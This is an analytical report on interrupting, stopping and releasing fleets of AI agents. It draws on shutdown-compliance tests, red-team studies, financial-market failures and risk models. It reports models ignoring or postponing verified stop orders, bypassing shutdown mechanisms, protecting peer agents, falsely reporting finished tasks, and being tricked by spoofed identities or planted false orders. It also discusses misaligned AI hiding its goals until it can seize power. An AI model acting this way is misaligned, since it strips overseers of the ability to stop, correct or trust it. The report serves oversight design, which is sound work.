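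Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined safe interruptibility for a single agent in 2016. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that an agent meets this definition if, despite interruptions, it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning, a common method, meets this standard if the agent explores enough. It keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. It updates the table using the best action available next, so it doesn't matter if an interruption then forces the agent to do something else.

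#### Two cars on a narrow road

With several agents, each one can also learn from interruptions to the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not brake when Bob's car is very close, because he fears a collision.

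Bob's car therefore learns to drive too close. It receives a small penalty, but it arrives sooner because Adam no longer brakes. When it snows and Adam wants to slow down, he doesn't dare. His controls work and nobody has ever interrupted Bob's car, yet Adam can no longer, in practice, interrupt his own. Fitting each car separately with a safely interruptible learning method would not prevent this.

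#### When the positive result holds

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a new standard for groups of agents. Agents must keep trying every action in every situation, and what an agent learns from a given experience must not depend on how often people interrupt the group. The researchers show that agents can meet this standard if each one sees what all the others did at each step, but not if each sees only its own actions.

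Their counterexample has two agents, a and b, that each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if their choices match. Suppose b currently favours 1 but picks at random 10% of the time. When a chooses 0, it earns the reward 5% of the time. If interruptions force b to choose 1 in nine steps out of ten, that figure drops to 0.5%. Agent a learns that 0 is a poor choice, although the drop comes from the interruptions to b.

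The researchers' remedy is to tell every agent, after each step, whether anyone has interrupted any of them. Agents then discard the affected steps and learn from the rest. The proof holds for any number of agents, but larger groups discard a much larger share of their steps. If staff interrupt each agent independently in 1% of steps, a group of 10 keeps about 90% of its steps, while a group of 1,000 keeps about 1 in 23,000.

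The proofs also assume a finite number of situations and actions, a world that every agent can see completely, and rewards within fixed limits. The agents in the proofs store what they learn in tables, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks, which today's agents run on, to future work. The theorems therefore don't guarantee anything for the supplier's agents. A developer that trains models on records of past work can still use the idea by labeling every run that staff stopped, along with the runs of other agents that were depending on it, and leaving them all out of training.

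### Tests on models from 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven recent models respond to an order to stop. They cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted the order and asked a model to continue. The recordings came from two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. With 50 recordings per source, six wordings of the order and ten cut-off points, there were 63,000 tests across the seven models.

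The models could stop, postpone the stop, refuse, or first ask a separate program to check the order's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as failures to obey. The tests measured only the models' answers, because no task command took effect and a reply of "stop" did not end any real process.

Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests on all three, but no model obeyed in every scenario.

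Biyani and colleagues also tested the orders as plain text, with no signature and no way to check one. These runs were smaller, with 300 replies per model on each set of programming tasks. In another test, they hid a false order in files and database results that the agent read during its task, and the correct response was to keep working. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped on a hidden false order |
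|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Most models obeyed far more often when they could check the order. Fable 5 went from ignoring almost a quarter of genuine orders to ignoring none, which suggests that much of its disobedience came from doubt about the sender.

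Even a failure rate of 0.3% would, on average, leave three of the supplier's 1,000 agents still working. The agents may also fail together, because all the agents in a fleet normally receive the same order in the same words.

#### Wording and timing

The wording of a stop order made a large difference to whether models obeyed it. Without a signature check, models most often failed to obey an order saying that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text) and must terminate immediately. They failed to obey it 20.6% of the time on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench, compared with only 0.9% and 3.1% for an order from a "human overseer". Kimi K3 treated one budget warning as a reason to hurry, replying that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. A stop order should therefore contain nothing that an agent could read as a deadline.

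Polite wording may also make agents less likely to obey. With the check available, "Stop now, please" was the least effective order in the developers' sessions, and Qwen failed to obey it 18.2% of the time. But results from one setting did not carry over reliably to another, so an operator has to test the exact words it plans to use.

The best moment to interrupt also depended on the model. DeepSeek's failures on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end. Qwen's failures on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called the order suspicious less often.

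#### Carrying on after a verified order

Some models confirmed that an order was genuine but still did not stop. This happened in 60.8% of the failures in the developers' sessions, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. In one test, Kimi K3 checked the order's signature and then asked to postpone stopping because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. A payment agent that reasoned this way might insist on sending the refunds it had already prepared.

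In the runs without a signature check, 77% of the disobedient replies carried on with the task without refusing or asking for more time. A monitor that searched the agents' text for refusals would miss these, so the supplier needs to count the actions agents take after the order.

On Terminal-Bench, the reason models gave most often was that the order looked suspicious (38.6% of failures). Most of these cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the available check. On SWE-bench, models gave no reason in 52.1% of failures. Another AI model sorted the replies into these categories, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

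#### How far the results reach

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each recording was to come from one. The programming tasks scored above 0.9 even before the order appeared. The developers' sessions scored 0.43 before the order and 0.79 after it, so the order made them look much more like tests. But transcripts of real use scored 0.81 on average, so by this measure the sessions looked no more artificial than real use. These estimates are only indirect evidence of what the tested models recognised.

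The tests also cannot detect an agent that prevents the order from being sent, for example by persuading its operator that all is well. Such an agent would score as fully obedient. All the tasks were in software, and each test involved one model answering alone.

#### Comparing the rates from different experiments

An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues produced much higher figures. Thorstad reports that the three most capable of the 13 models tested bypassed a shutdown mechanism between 88% and 95% of the time to keep solving maths problems. He adds that a team at DeepMind eliminated this behaviour in three models by telling them how to shut themselves down.

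Averaging such numbers or reading them as a trend would be a mistake. A model must act against the control to get round a shutdown mechanism, but in the *ShutdownMod* tests it could fail just by issuing its next routine command. The result also depends on how clear the order is, whether the model can verify it and how much work remains. Fable 5's failure rate on the same set of tasks could correctly be reported as either 0% or 23%.

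#### Letting another model be shut down

In a fleet, one agent may have to assess another or pass on the order that stops it. Potter and colleagues reported that models sometimes protect a fellow AI model, a tendency they call peer preservation. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, tested whether this reflects a special loyalty between AI systems. It kept the history of the working relationship the same but replaced the AI colleague with a human employee, who would lose their job if the model gave them a low score. Across four models, the tendency to protect the AI colleague was no stronger than for the human.

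That makes a general reluctance to harm a colleague a more likely explanation than a pact between machines, at least in the one setting the replication compared. Either would be a problem for the supplier if one payment agent's report decides whether another gets stopped, because the report may be too favorable. The bank's record of returned refunds is a better basis for the decision.

### Agents that obey the wrong person

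An agent can also be too obedient and stop on a false order. In the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine order but stopped on 26 of the 32 false ones, while Qwen did the reverse. DeepSeek was the only model to fail on fewer than 10% of genuine Terminal-Bench orders and fewer than 20% of false ones when no signature check was available. The exact ranking is uncertain because each model received only 32 false orders, 20 of them hidden in code files.

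In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed the same weakness in agents that ran continuously. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

The case in which a stranger took the display name of an agent's owner comes from this study. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the stranger's user ID had not changed, and refused. The stranger then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation, and the agent accepted the name as proof. According to the case summary, the agent complied with the order to shut down, but according to a caption it only began preparing to, so it is unclear how far the shutdown went.

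In another case, a person with no authority over an agent talked it into standing down without forging anything. The agent, Ash, had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of the researchers rejected each apology as inadequate and demanded more, until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but the announcements were worthless because it could not halt its own processing and replied whenever someone new addressed it. When its owner told it that it did not have to leave, it agreed at once.

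Shapira and colleagues also led an agent to try to shut down other agents. Deceiving one agent in a fleet could therefore affect many others.

#### What this means for authenticating orders

An agent should not accept a display name, a confident tone or knowledge of the finance director's habits as proof of authority. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent its owner's permanent user ID, which would have exposed the stranger in the new channel. This works only on a platform that has such IDs, but a digital signature can travel with the order between email, chat and other systems.

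The *ShutdownMod* results suggest that agents should not decide for themselves whether to check an order. The supplier could have an ordinary program verify every order first, discard the false ones and pass on the rest with a confirmation. Text that an agent finds in a document or database would never count as an order. Rejected attempts on one channel should also raise suspicion of orders on the others, which requires a shared record of those attempts.

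If the checking program is down and nobody can verify an order, the supplier can follow the same rule as for a broken gate, pausing the payment agents and keeping the gas leak agents working while a person investigates.

### Stand-down drills

In a stand-down drill, an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost all system access and ceased all activity. Homeland Security Newswire recommends giving agents no system access until the organisation is sure they will obey. It gives no results from a completed drill.

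The supplier could run all 1,000 agents against copies of its database and the bank's system, and send the order partway through the night's work. The drill should answer these questions separately:

- Did the agents obey? Staff leave the gate open for the first minute and count the actions that agents attempt after the order. If staff withdrew the credentials immediately, a disobedient agent would be hard to tell from an obedient one.
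- Is access gone? Staff then close the gate, withdraw the credentials and try each old credential themselves.
- Has activity ceased? Staff look for running programs, sub-agents and scheduled tasks as well as new requests.
- Do the agents' reports match the facts? Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task when the system showed otherwise.

For the third check, staff should watch for longer than the longest scheduled interval. In the same study, ordinary requests led agents to start background programs with no condition for ending, and the agents' software was set to wake them every 30 minutes to look for work. Ten minutes without activity would not have ruled out a sleeping agent or a background program that had not yet done anything visible.

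Because the whole fleet takes part, the drill also shows whether the orchestrator gives a stopped agent's customers to another agent. If it does, the refunds will still go out even if every agent obeyed.

The supplier should vary the wording and timing of the order between drills, and sometimes order a hold instead of a stop. It should also occasionally send a false order, which the agents should ignore. Full drills are expensive, so the supplier could first test many wordings on its own recordings of past refund runs, using the method of Biyani and colleagues, who have published their code.

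If a few agents disobey but the gate blocks everything they attempt, the supplier might reasonably go ahead with the release while it looks for the cause. An old credential that still works is a reason to postpone it. The supplier should repeat the drill after any change to the model, the instructions or the tools. A drill in which all 1,000 agents stop is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate tests, because every agent received the same words at the same moment.

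## Estimating the risk of acting too early or out of step

Before releasing a fleet, an operator needs to estimate how often agents will act when they should be waiting, and how many will do so at once. Staff can probably repair the damage by morning if one of the supplier's payment agents starts early, but if all 200 start early together, the agents may send refunds based on records that nobody has corrected yet. Fleets of AI agents have a short history, so an analyst also has to learn from older automated systems. US officials have investigated in detail two failures of such systems in financial markets.

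### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software traded far more shares than its customers had ordered, and Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), an order from the US securities regulator, explains what went wrong.

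A stock exchange was starting a new trading programme that day, and Knight had written code for it. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server. Nobody else checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

The missed server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag started the new code on seven servers, which handled orders correctly, but on the eighth it started Power Peg. It had once counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders led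 to about 4 million trades.

The servers acted out of step because one was running different instructions from the other seven. Installing the code in stages did not reveal the fault, probably because orders for the new programme began only on 1 August.

Between 08:01 and the market's opening at 09:30, a system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alarms and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw unexplained shares accumulating in an account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. This made things worse, because those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

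Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). If the trading loss grew steadily, it grew by about $10 million a minute, so stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

An analyst could have estimated the chance of such an error in advance. Suppose a technician misses any given server once in 1,000 installations. With eight servers and 50 updates a year, the chance of at least one missed server in a year is:

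1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%

If a second person catches 90% of these errors, the chance falls to about 4%. The second person has to compare the servers directly, because a check against the technician's list would miss any server missing from it.

### The flash crash of May 2010

In Knight's case, one firm's software failed on its own, but on 6 May 2010 trading programs at many firms reacted to one another. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% that afternoon, fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast.

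At 14:32, a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. The program set its selling speed by the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. It sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, in 13 minutes. By 14:45:28, buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

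At that moment, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause broke the cycle, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The pause covered only the E-mini, and some individual shares kept falling.

A simple model shows why a brief pause might have such a large effect. If each action sets off r further actions on average, and each of those sets off r more, one initial action leads on average to this many in total:

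1 / (1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99, so a control that lowers r from 0.99 to 0.9 removes nine-tenths of the actions. If r is 1 or more, the total has no upper limit in the model.

The supplier's agents could create a similar cycle if the bank became slow and every payment agent resent its requests. The supplier could estimate r by counting the repeated requests that follow each delayed one. It would also need to choose a pause length that suits its own agents. A five-second pause was long for trading programs in 2010, but an agent that acts every five seconds would miss only one action.

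### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Agents can also fail together without reacting to one another, if they all depend on the same faulty thing. Engineers who design backup equipment often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. If each part fails with probability p, the model assigns a share β (beta) of that probability to a cause that makes every part fail at once. The rest is independent:

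- probability of a shared failure: β × p
- probability that a given part fails independently: (1 − β) × p

Suppose each of 1,000 held agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting early each day. The next table shows what happens as more of that risk comes from causes the agents share.

| β | Chance of at least one early act in a day | Chance that all 1,000 act early in a day | Average time between mass actions | Average number of early acts per day |
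|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | Negligible | None expected | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 8.6% | 1 in 100,000 | 274 years | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 1 in 20,000 | 55 years | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 27 years | 0.1 |

The average number of early acts is the same in every row, so an operator who tracks only the average will not notice the difference between them. Counting the days with an incident is worse, because that count falls as β rises, making the fleet appear safer.

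If 1,000 operators run similar fleets, and each fleet has a mass action every 274 years on average, one of them will have a mass action about every 100 days. That rate may therefore be too high overall, even if it sounds acceptable for one fleet.

The shared part of the risk can also account for most of the cost. Suppose putting right one early agent costs $1,000 and putting right all 1,000 at once costs $50 million. With β at 0.1, independent errors cost an average of $90 a day and mass actions an average of $500, so the shared tenth of the risk accounts for about 85% of the cost.

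The model is crude because it covers only failures of one agent or of all agents at once, while a misleading document might affect 300 of the 1,000. Still, it needs only two numbers, and it keeps an analyst from multiplying 1,000 small probabilities together and concluding that mass action is impossible.

### Estimating beta for copies of one model

When failures are rare, β is roughly the chance that a second copy fails given that the first has failed. If two copies each fail in 100 of 100,000 runs, and in 40 runs both fail, β is about 40%. For duplicated hardware, engineers often assume values of up to about 10%. β is probably much higher for copies of one model.

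*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran the same small model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. If the two agents failed equally often, then when one failed, the other also failed about 95% of the time.

That figure is not β itself, because the failures may have been linked for other reasons. The second agent worked from the first one's output, so bad work by the first may have caused the second to fail, and some missions may have been too hard for any agent. The researchers therefore replaced one of the agents with a different model. This significantly weakened the link between failures, so at least part of that link came from sharing a model. Using a model from another vendor made no clear further difference.

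Models from different vendors may also be very similar. Kim and colleagues found that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Other measurements point the same way:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.
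- *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a study of nine AI judges from seven model families, which were worth only about two independent votes.
- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%.

The third result means that an analyst who tests agents only in pairs could badly underestimate how often a whole fleet fails, so tests have to include large groups. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small sample.

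Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if an analyst assumes the wrong form of dependence between agents' failures, a larger sample only narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer. They instead calculate the lowest reliability consistent with the joint failures they have measured. On data from four agents working in sequence, adding four more measurements of joint failures raised the reliability they could guarantee from 25% to 41%.

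None of these studies measured agents acting before a release. An agent that gets a maths problem wrong may still be good at waiting, and β may differ between maths errors and early actions. Without better evidence, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several AI models check an action, treats models from one family as highly correlated, up to the point where they all fail together. The supplier could likewise plan for a β of 1 until its own tests justify a lower figure.

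#### Measuring it in one's own fleet

The gate's log is useful because it records the requests agents make during a hold. Sixty refused requests on 60 different nights are probably separate mistakes, while 60 refused requests from 60 agents within the same minute very likely have a common cause. Refused requests are also much more frequent than early payments, so the supplier can learn from them without waiting for an early payment to happen.

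The log will contain few examples of rare shared causes. The supplier can create some in a test copy of the fleet, for example by setting a clock ten minutes fast or adding an ambiguous sentence to the instructions. It can then count how many agents act. The supplier also needs to estimate how often each cause would occur in real use and whether the gate would still stop the agents. The following numbers are invented.

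| Shared cause | Occurrences per year | Chance that the gate lets the agents act | Mass early actions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Fast clock, gate uses another clock | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0002 |
| Fast clock, gate uses the same clock | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The ambiguous instruction is ten times as common as the fast clock, but it causes a mass action only once in 500 years. If the gate depends on the same clock as the agents, the fast clock causes a mass action every five years. Tomašev and colleagues argue that layers of defence work well together only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. An analyst should therefore look for causes that affect both the agents and their gate before refining β for the agents alone.

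### The unilateralist's curse

People can also release a fleet too early. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can act on behalf of everyone. Each person's estimate of whether the action would do good contains some error. Since one person is enough, the most optimistic member decides for the group, so the action can go ahead even when it is harmful and most members know it.

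Suppose five managers can each release the supplier's fleet, the fleet is not ready, and each manager wrongly approves with probability 5%. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is:

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%

If the supplier requires a majority, at least three of the five managers must make the same mistake, and the chance of a wrong release falls to about 0.12%. If any one manager can release, adding managers greatly increases that chance, to 64% with 20 managers.

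The same problem arises if agents can release one another. If any of 1,000 agents could start the rest, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of wrongly concluding that the release had come, the whole fleet would start early on 9.5% of days. The agents' errors would be completely independent, but any one of them would start every agent.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position share what they know and, if they still disagree, give weight to the group's judgement instead of acting alone. They also describe the reverse problem, in which any one person can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, and good actions may never happen.

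#### Why stopping may need another rule

A rule that makes early release unlikely can make a stop too slow. Suppose each of the five managers has a 20% chance of missing a real danger and, as before, a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there. The table shows how the number of votes needed for a stop affects the chance of each error.

| Votes needed out of five | Chance of a false stop when all is well | Chance of missing a real danger |
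|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 67% |

The majority rule that worked well for the release would miss about one in 17 dangers. A rule that lets any one manager stop the fleet, as anyone may stop Perez's escalator, would miss almost no dangers but cause many false stops.

The best voting rule for a fleet depends on how much false stops and missed dangers cost. Suppose 10% of managers' decisions involve a real danger, a false stop costs $1 million and a missed danger costs $40 million. The average cost of mistakes is then about $205,000 per decision if one vote is enough to stop the fleet, $47,000 if two are needed and $233,000 if three are. Requiring two votes would therefore be best, but if a missed danger cost $400 million, requiring only one would be best.

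The supplier can get much of the benefit of both rules by letting any one manager pause the payment agents, but requiring two to order a full stop and three to approve a new release.

#### When managers make the same mistake

All these figures assume that the managers judge independently, but they may have read the same report or trust the same colleague. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model of shared judgement. With probability ρ (rho), all members of a group are right or wrong together; otherwise, they judge independently. The next table applies this model to the five managers.

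| Rule | Error if independent | Error if ρ = 0.5 | Error if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may release: wrong release | 22.6% | 13.8% | 5% |
| Majority needed to release: wrong release | 0.12% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Any one may stop: danger missed | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |
| Majority needed to stop: danger missed | 5.8% | 12.9% | 20% |

Shared judgement makes it less dangerous to let any one manager release the fleet, because there are fewer separate chances for somebody to be wrong. But it removes most of the protection that the safer rules provide. With ρ at 0.5, a majority wrongly releases the fleet 22 times as often as it would with independent judgement, and with ρ at 1, five managers are no better than one. The rule that anyone may stop the fleet is weakened even more, since it relies on at least one manager noticing what the others missed.

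Replacing the managers with copies of an AI model could bring ρ close to 1. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* finds that adding reviewers of the same kind cannot reduce the risk below the share of faults that all of them miss. One reviewer of a different kind can do better than any number of the same kind if the chance that it and the original agent both miss a fault is smaller than that share.

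Using different models may not prevent a shared mistake if they all see the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who decided by a two-thirds vote. When all three relied on one faulty piece of evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3% of the time. Giving them different model labels reduced this only to 96.8%, while giving them separate routes to the evidence reduced it to 6.7%. The researchers programmed the shared fault into the simulation, so these figures illustrate how the problem works but don't measure how often it occurs. The supplier should still have one manager check the bank's records and another check the customers' original details, instead of sending both the same summary.

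The program that counts the votes can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied the beta-factor model to three AI agents that read official hazard warnings for chemicals and voted on the answer. They did not know β, so they tried values from 0 to 1. With a perfect vote counter, their upper estimate of the chance of a wrong result rose only from 6.1% to 7.1% as β increased. Shared failures added little because the team defined them as a share of the best agent's failures, which were rare. A counter that failed 5% of the time raised the estimate from 6.1% to 10.8%. β would matter much more in a fleet of identical agents, which has no better agent to limit the shared failures.

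### Whether misaligned systems would give a warning

In the cases so far, agents or people act early by mistake. In a catastrophic version of the risk, many misaligned AI systems (ones pursuing goals that conflict with what people want) act together to take power from people. Researchers disagree about whether smaller incidents would come first.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a reason to expect few warnings. A misaligned system that understands that people watch it and can retrain it or switch it off has a reason to behave well until it expects to succeed. If it acted against them sooner, it would probably fail and lose the chance to pursue its goals later. Weaker systems may misjudge this and reveal themselves, but more capable ones should do so less often. People could then take the falling number of incidents as a sign of safety.

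This argument holds only if the system has goals that last from one task to the next, values them enough to wait, and judges correctly when people could still stop it. Thorstad's objection to the shutdown argument, that resistance depends on an agent's goals, applies here too.

The counterargument is that although such systems would want to wait, many of them probably could not all do it well. Suppose 1,000 misaligned systems are waiting, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of wrongly deciding that the moment has come. If their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one acts within a year. It would probably fail, and its attempt would warn people. The chance of such a warning within a year would fall below 4% only if each system misjudged the moment less than about once in 10 million days.

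The beta factor shows where the two sides differ. If all 1,000 systems make the same judgement because they run the same model, the yearly chance of any early act is about 0.4% rather than 97%, but when the error comes, all of them act at once. Their joint action could still fail. If it did, it would be a very clear warning, though a much more dangerous one than a single system acting alone.

#### Thresholds for joining in

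The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 work on crowds helps explain why small warnings may or may not appear. In his model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually everyone joins. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one person. An observer would therefore see very different outcomes from two almost identical crowds.

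Those who expect warnings assume, in effect, that AI systems' thresholds would vary widely, so a few would act when hardly any others had. Others expect silence because they assume that capable systems would have high and similar thresholds, especially if they shared a model. Neither side has measured these thresholds. The threshold model also shows why a small incident is hard to interpret, because a system that acts alone might come from a harmless group or from one that was very close to mass action.

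#### Mass action without a plan

Many agents could also turn harmful together without waiting for anything. Anderson, who warns that copies of a model may go wrong in the same situation, calls these events "sudden turns". He writes that harmful ideas could spread from one agent to another, or that something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, could affect all the agents that use it.

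Such a failure might give no warning because the situation had never arisen before. Even if a developer showed convincingly that its agents had no lasting secret goal, they could still turn suddenly. Anderson considers these failures less dangerous than deliberate coordination between agents that are hiding their goals, but he thinks AI companies underestimate them. He also cites work by Papadopoulos and others that found it is currently easy to prevent harmful behaviour from spreading between agents, though he suspects their simulation may have been unrealistic.

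The July 2026 incident gives each side some support. It was an early, visible failure of the kind the counterargument predicts. But the agents were trying to pass a test, so it is weak evidence about systems that would wait for a chance to take power. OpenAI had also seen signs in May, so even a clear warning helps only if people understand and act on it.

### What a record without incidents can show

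If no incident occurs in n independent trials, an analyst can be 95% confident that the probability of an incident per trial is below about 3/n. Suppose the supplier runs its 1,000 agents for a year and none acts early. If errors are independent, the year counts as 365,000 trials, one per agent per day, and the analyst can be 95% confident that the probability of an agent acting early on a given day is below about 1 in 122,000.

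For a shared failure, the same year provides only 365 trials, one per day, because the whole fleet fails together or not at all. The supplier can therefore say only that the daily probability is below about 1 in 122. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 820 years without an incident. Records from other operators' fleets would help, but much less if those fleets run the same model and a single fault could affect all of them.

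A quiet record is weaker evidence still about systems that would wait. Suppose an analyst begins with these invented probabilities:

| Possibility | Probability at the start | Chance of a quiet year | Probability after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems are not misaligned | 80% | 100% | 88.9% |
| They are misaligned and bad at waiting | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| They are misaligned and good at waiting | 10% | 95% | 10.6% |

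The quiet year is evidence of safety, since it lowers the total probability of misalignment from 20% to about 11%. Almost all of that drop comes from ruling out misaligned systems that are bad at waiting. The probability of misaligned systems that are good at waiting rises slightly, and further quiet years would reduce it only very slowly.

To learn more about that possibility, an analyst needs evidence that doesn't depend on the systems' behavior. Probes of a model's internal activity, like those in OpenAI's monitoring, might provide some. But researchers would first have to show that the probes can detect a hidden goal, for example by testing them on models trained to have one.

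## Who may order a release or a stop

Even a good estimate of the risk is of little use unless somebody is entitled to act on it. At 03:05 a database engineer at the energy supplier may know that refunds are going to strangers but lack the authority to stop the fleet, while the finance director, who has that authority, is asleep.

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides four separate questions:

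- Who has the technical means to stop the system, and which parts of it can they reach?
- Who is entitled to order the stop?
- What evidence is enough to justify it?
- Whose knowledge counts when people judge that evidence?

The people who can recommend a stop may differ from those who can order one. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Employees can therefore contribute what they know, but the operator decides. The supplier could do the same by letting any engineer recommend a stop and naming one manager on each shift who may order it.

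A release raises the same questions. The finance director is entitled to approve the refunds, but the engineer knows more about whether the agents are reading the right column.

### Why each company can stop only part of a fleet

The supplier's agents depend on the supplier, which lawyers would call the deployer, and on a model developer and a cloud company. Each company controls some of the places where someone can stop an agent. The entries below are typical, but contracts differ.

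| Company | What it can stop | What entitles it to do so | What it knows at 03:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's answers to the agents | Its terms of service | How many requests the agents send, but not which account numbers are correct |
| Supplier | Its own agents, gate and credentials | Its control of the fleet | That the bank is returning refunds, and why |
| Cloud company | The servers that it rents to the supplier | Its contract with the supplier | That the servers are busy |

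If the developer or the cloud company orders a stop, the agents may keep running by using another model or other servers. The supplier comes closest to full control because it holds the gate and the credentials. But if the fault is in the model, only the developer can protect its other customers, and it may not know about the fault until the supplier reports it.

Releasing the fleet requires the supplier's approval, the model and the servers, so any of the three companies can usually prevent a release. However, none can be sure of stopping everything alone.

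The supplier can prepare for this by agreeing with the other two companies on who may call them at night to request a stop, what proof of identity the caller must give and how quickly the companies will act.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out whether such gaps matter in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. A copy from May 2026 held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers.

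The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm, and Perez dropped 187 incidents in which it was not. For the remaining 1,213, the models recorded what had stopped the system.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
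| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

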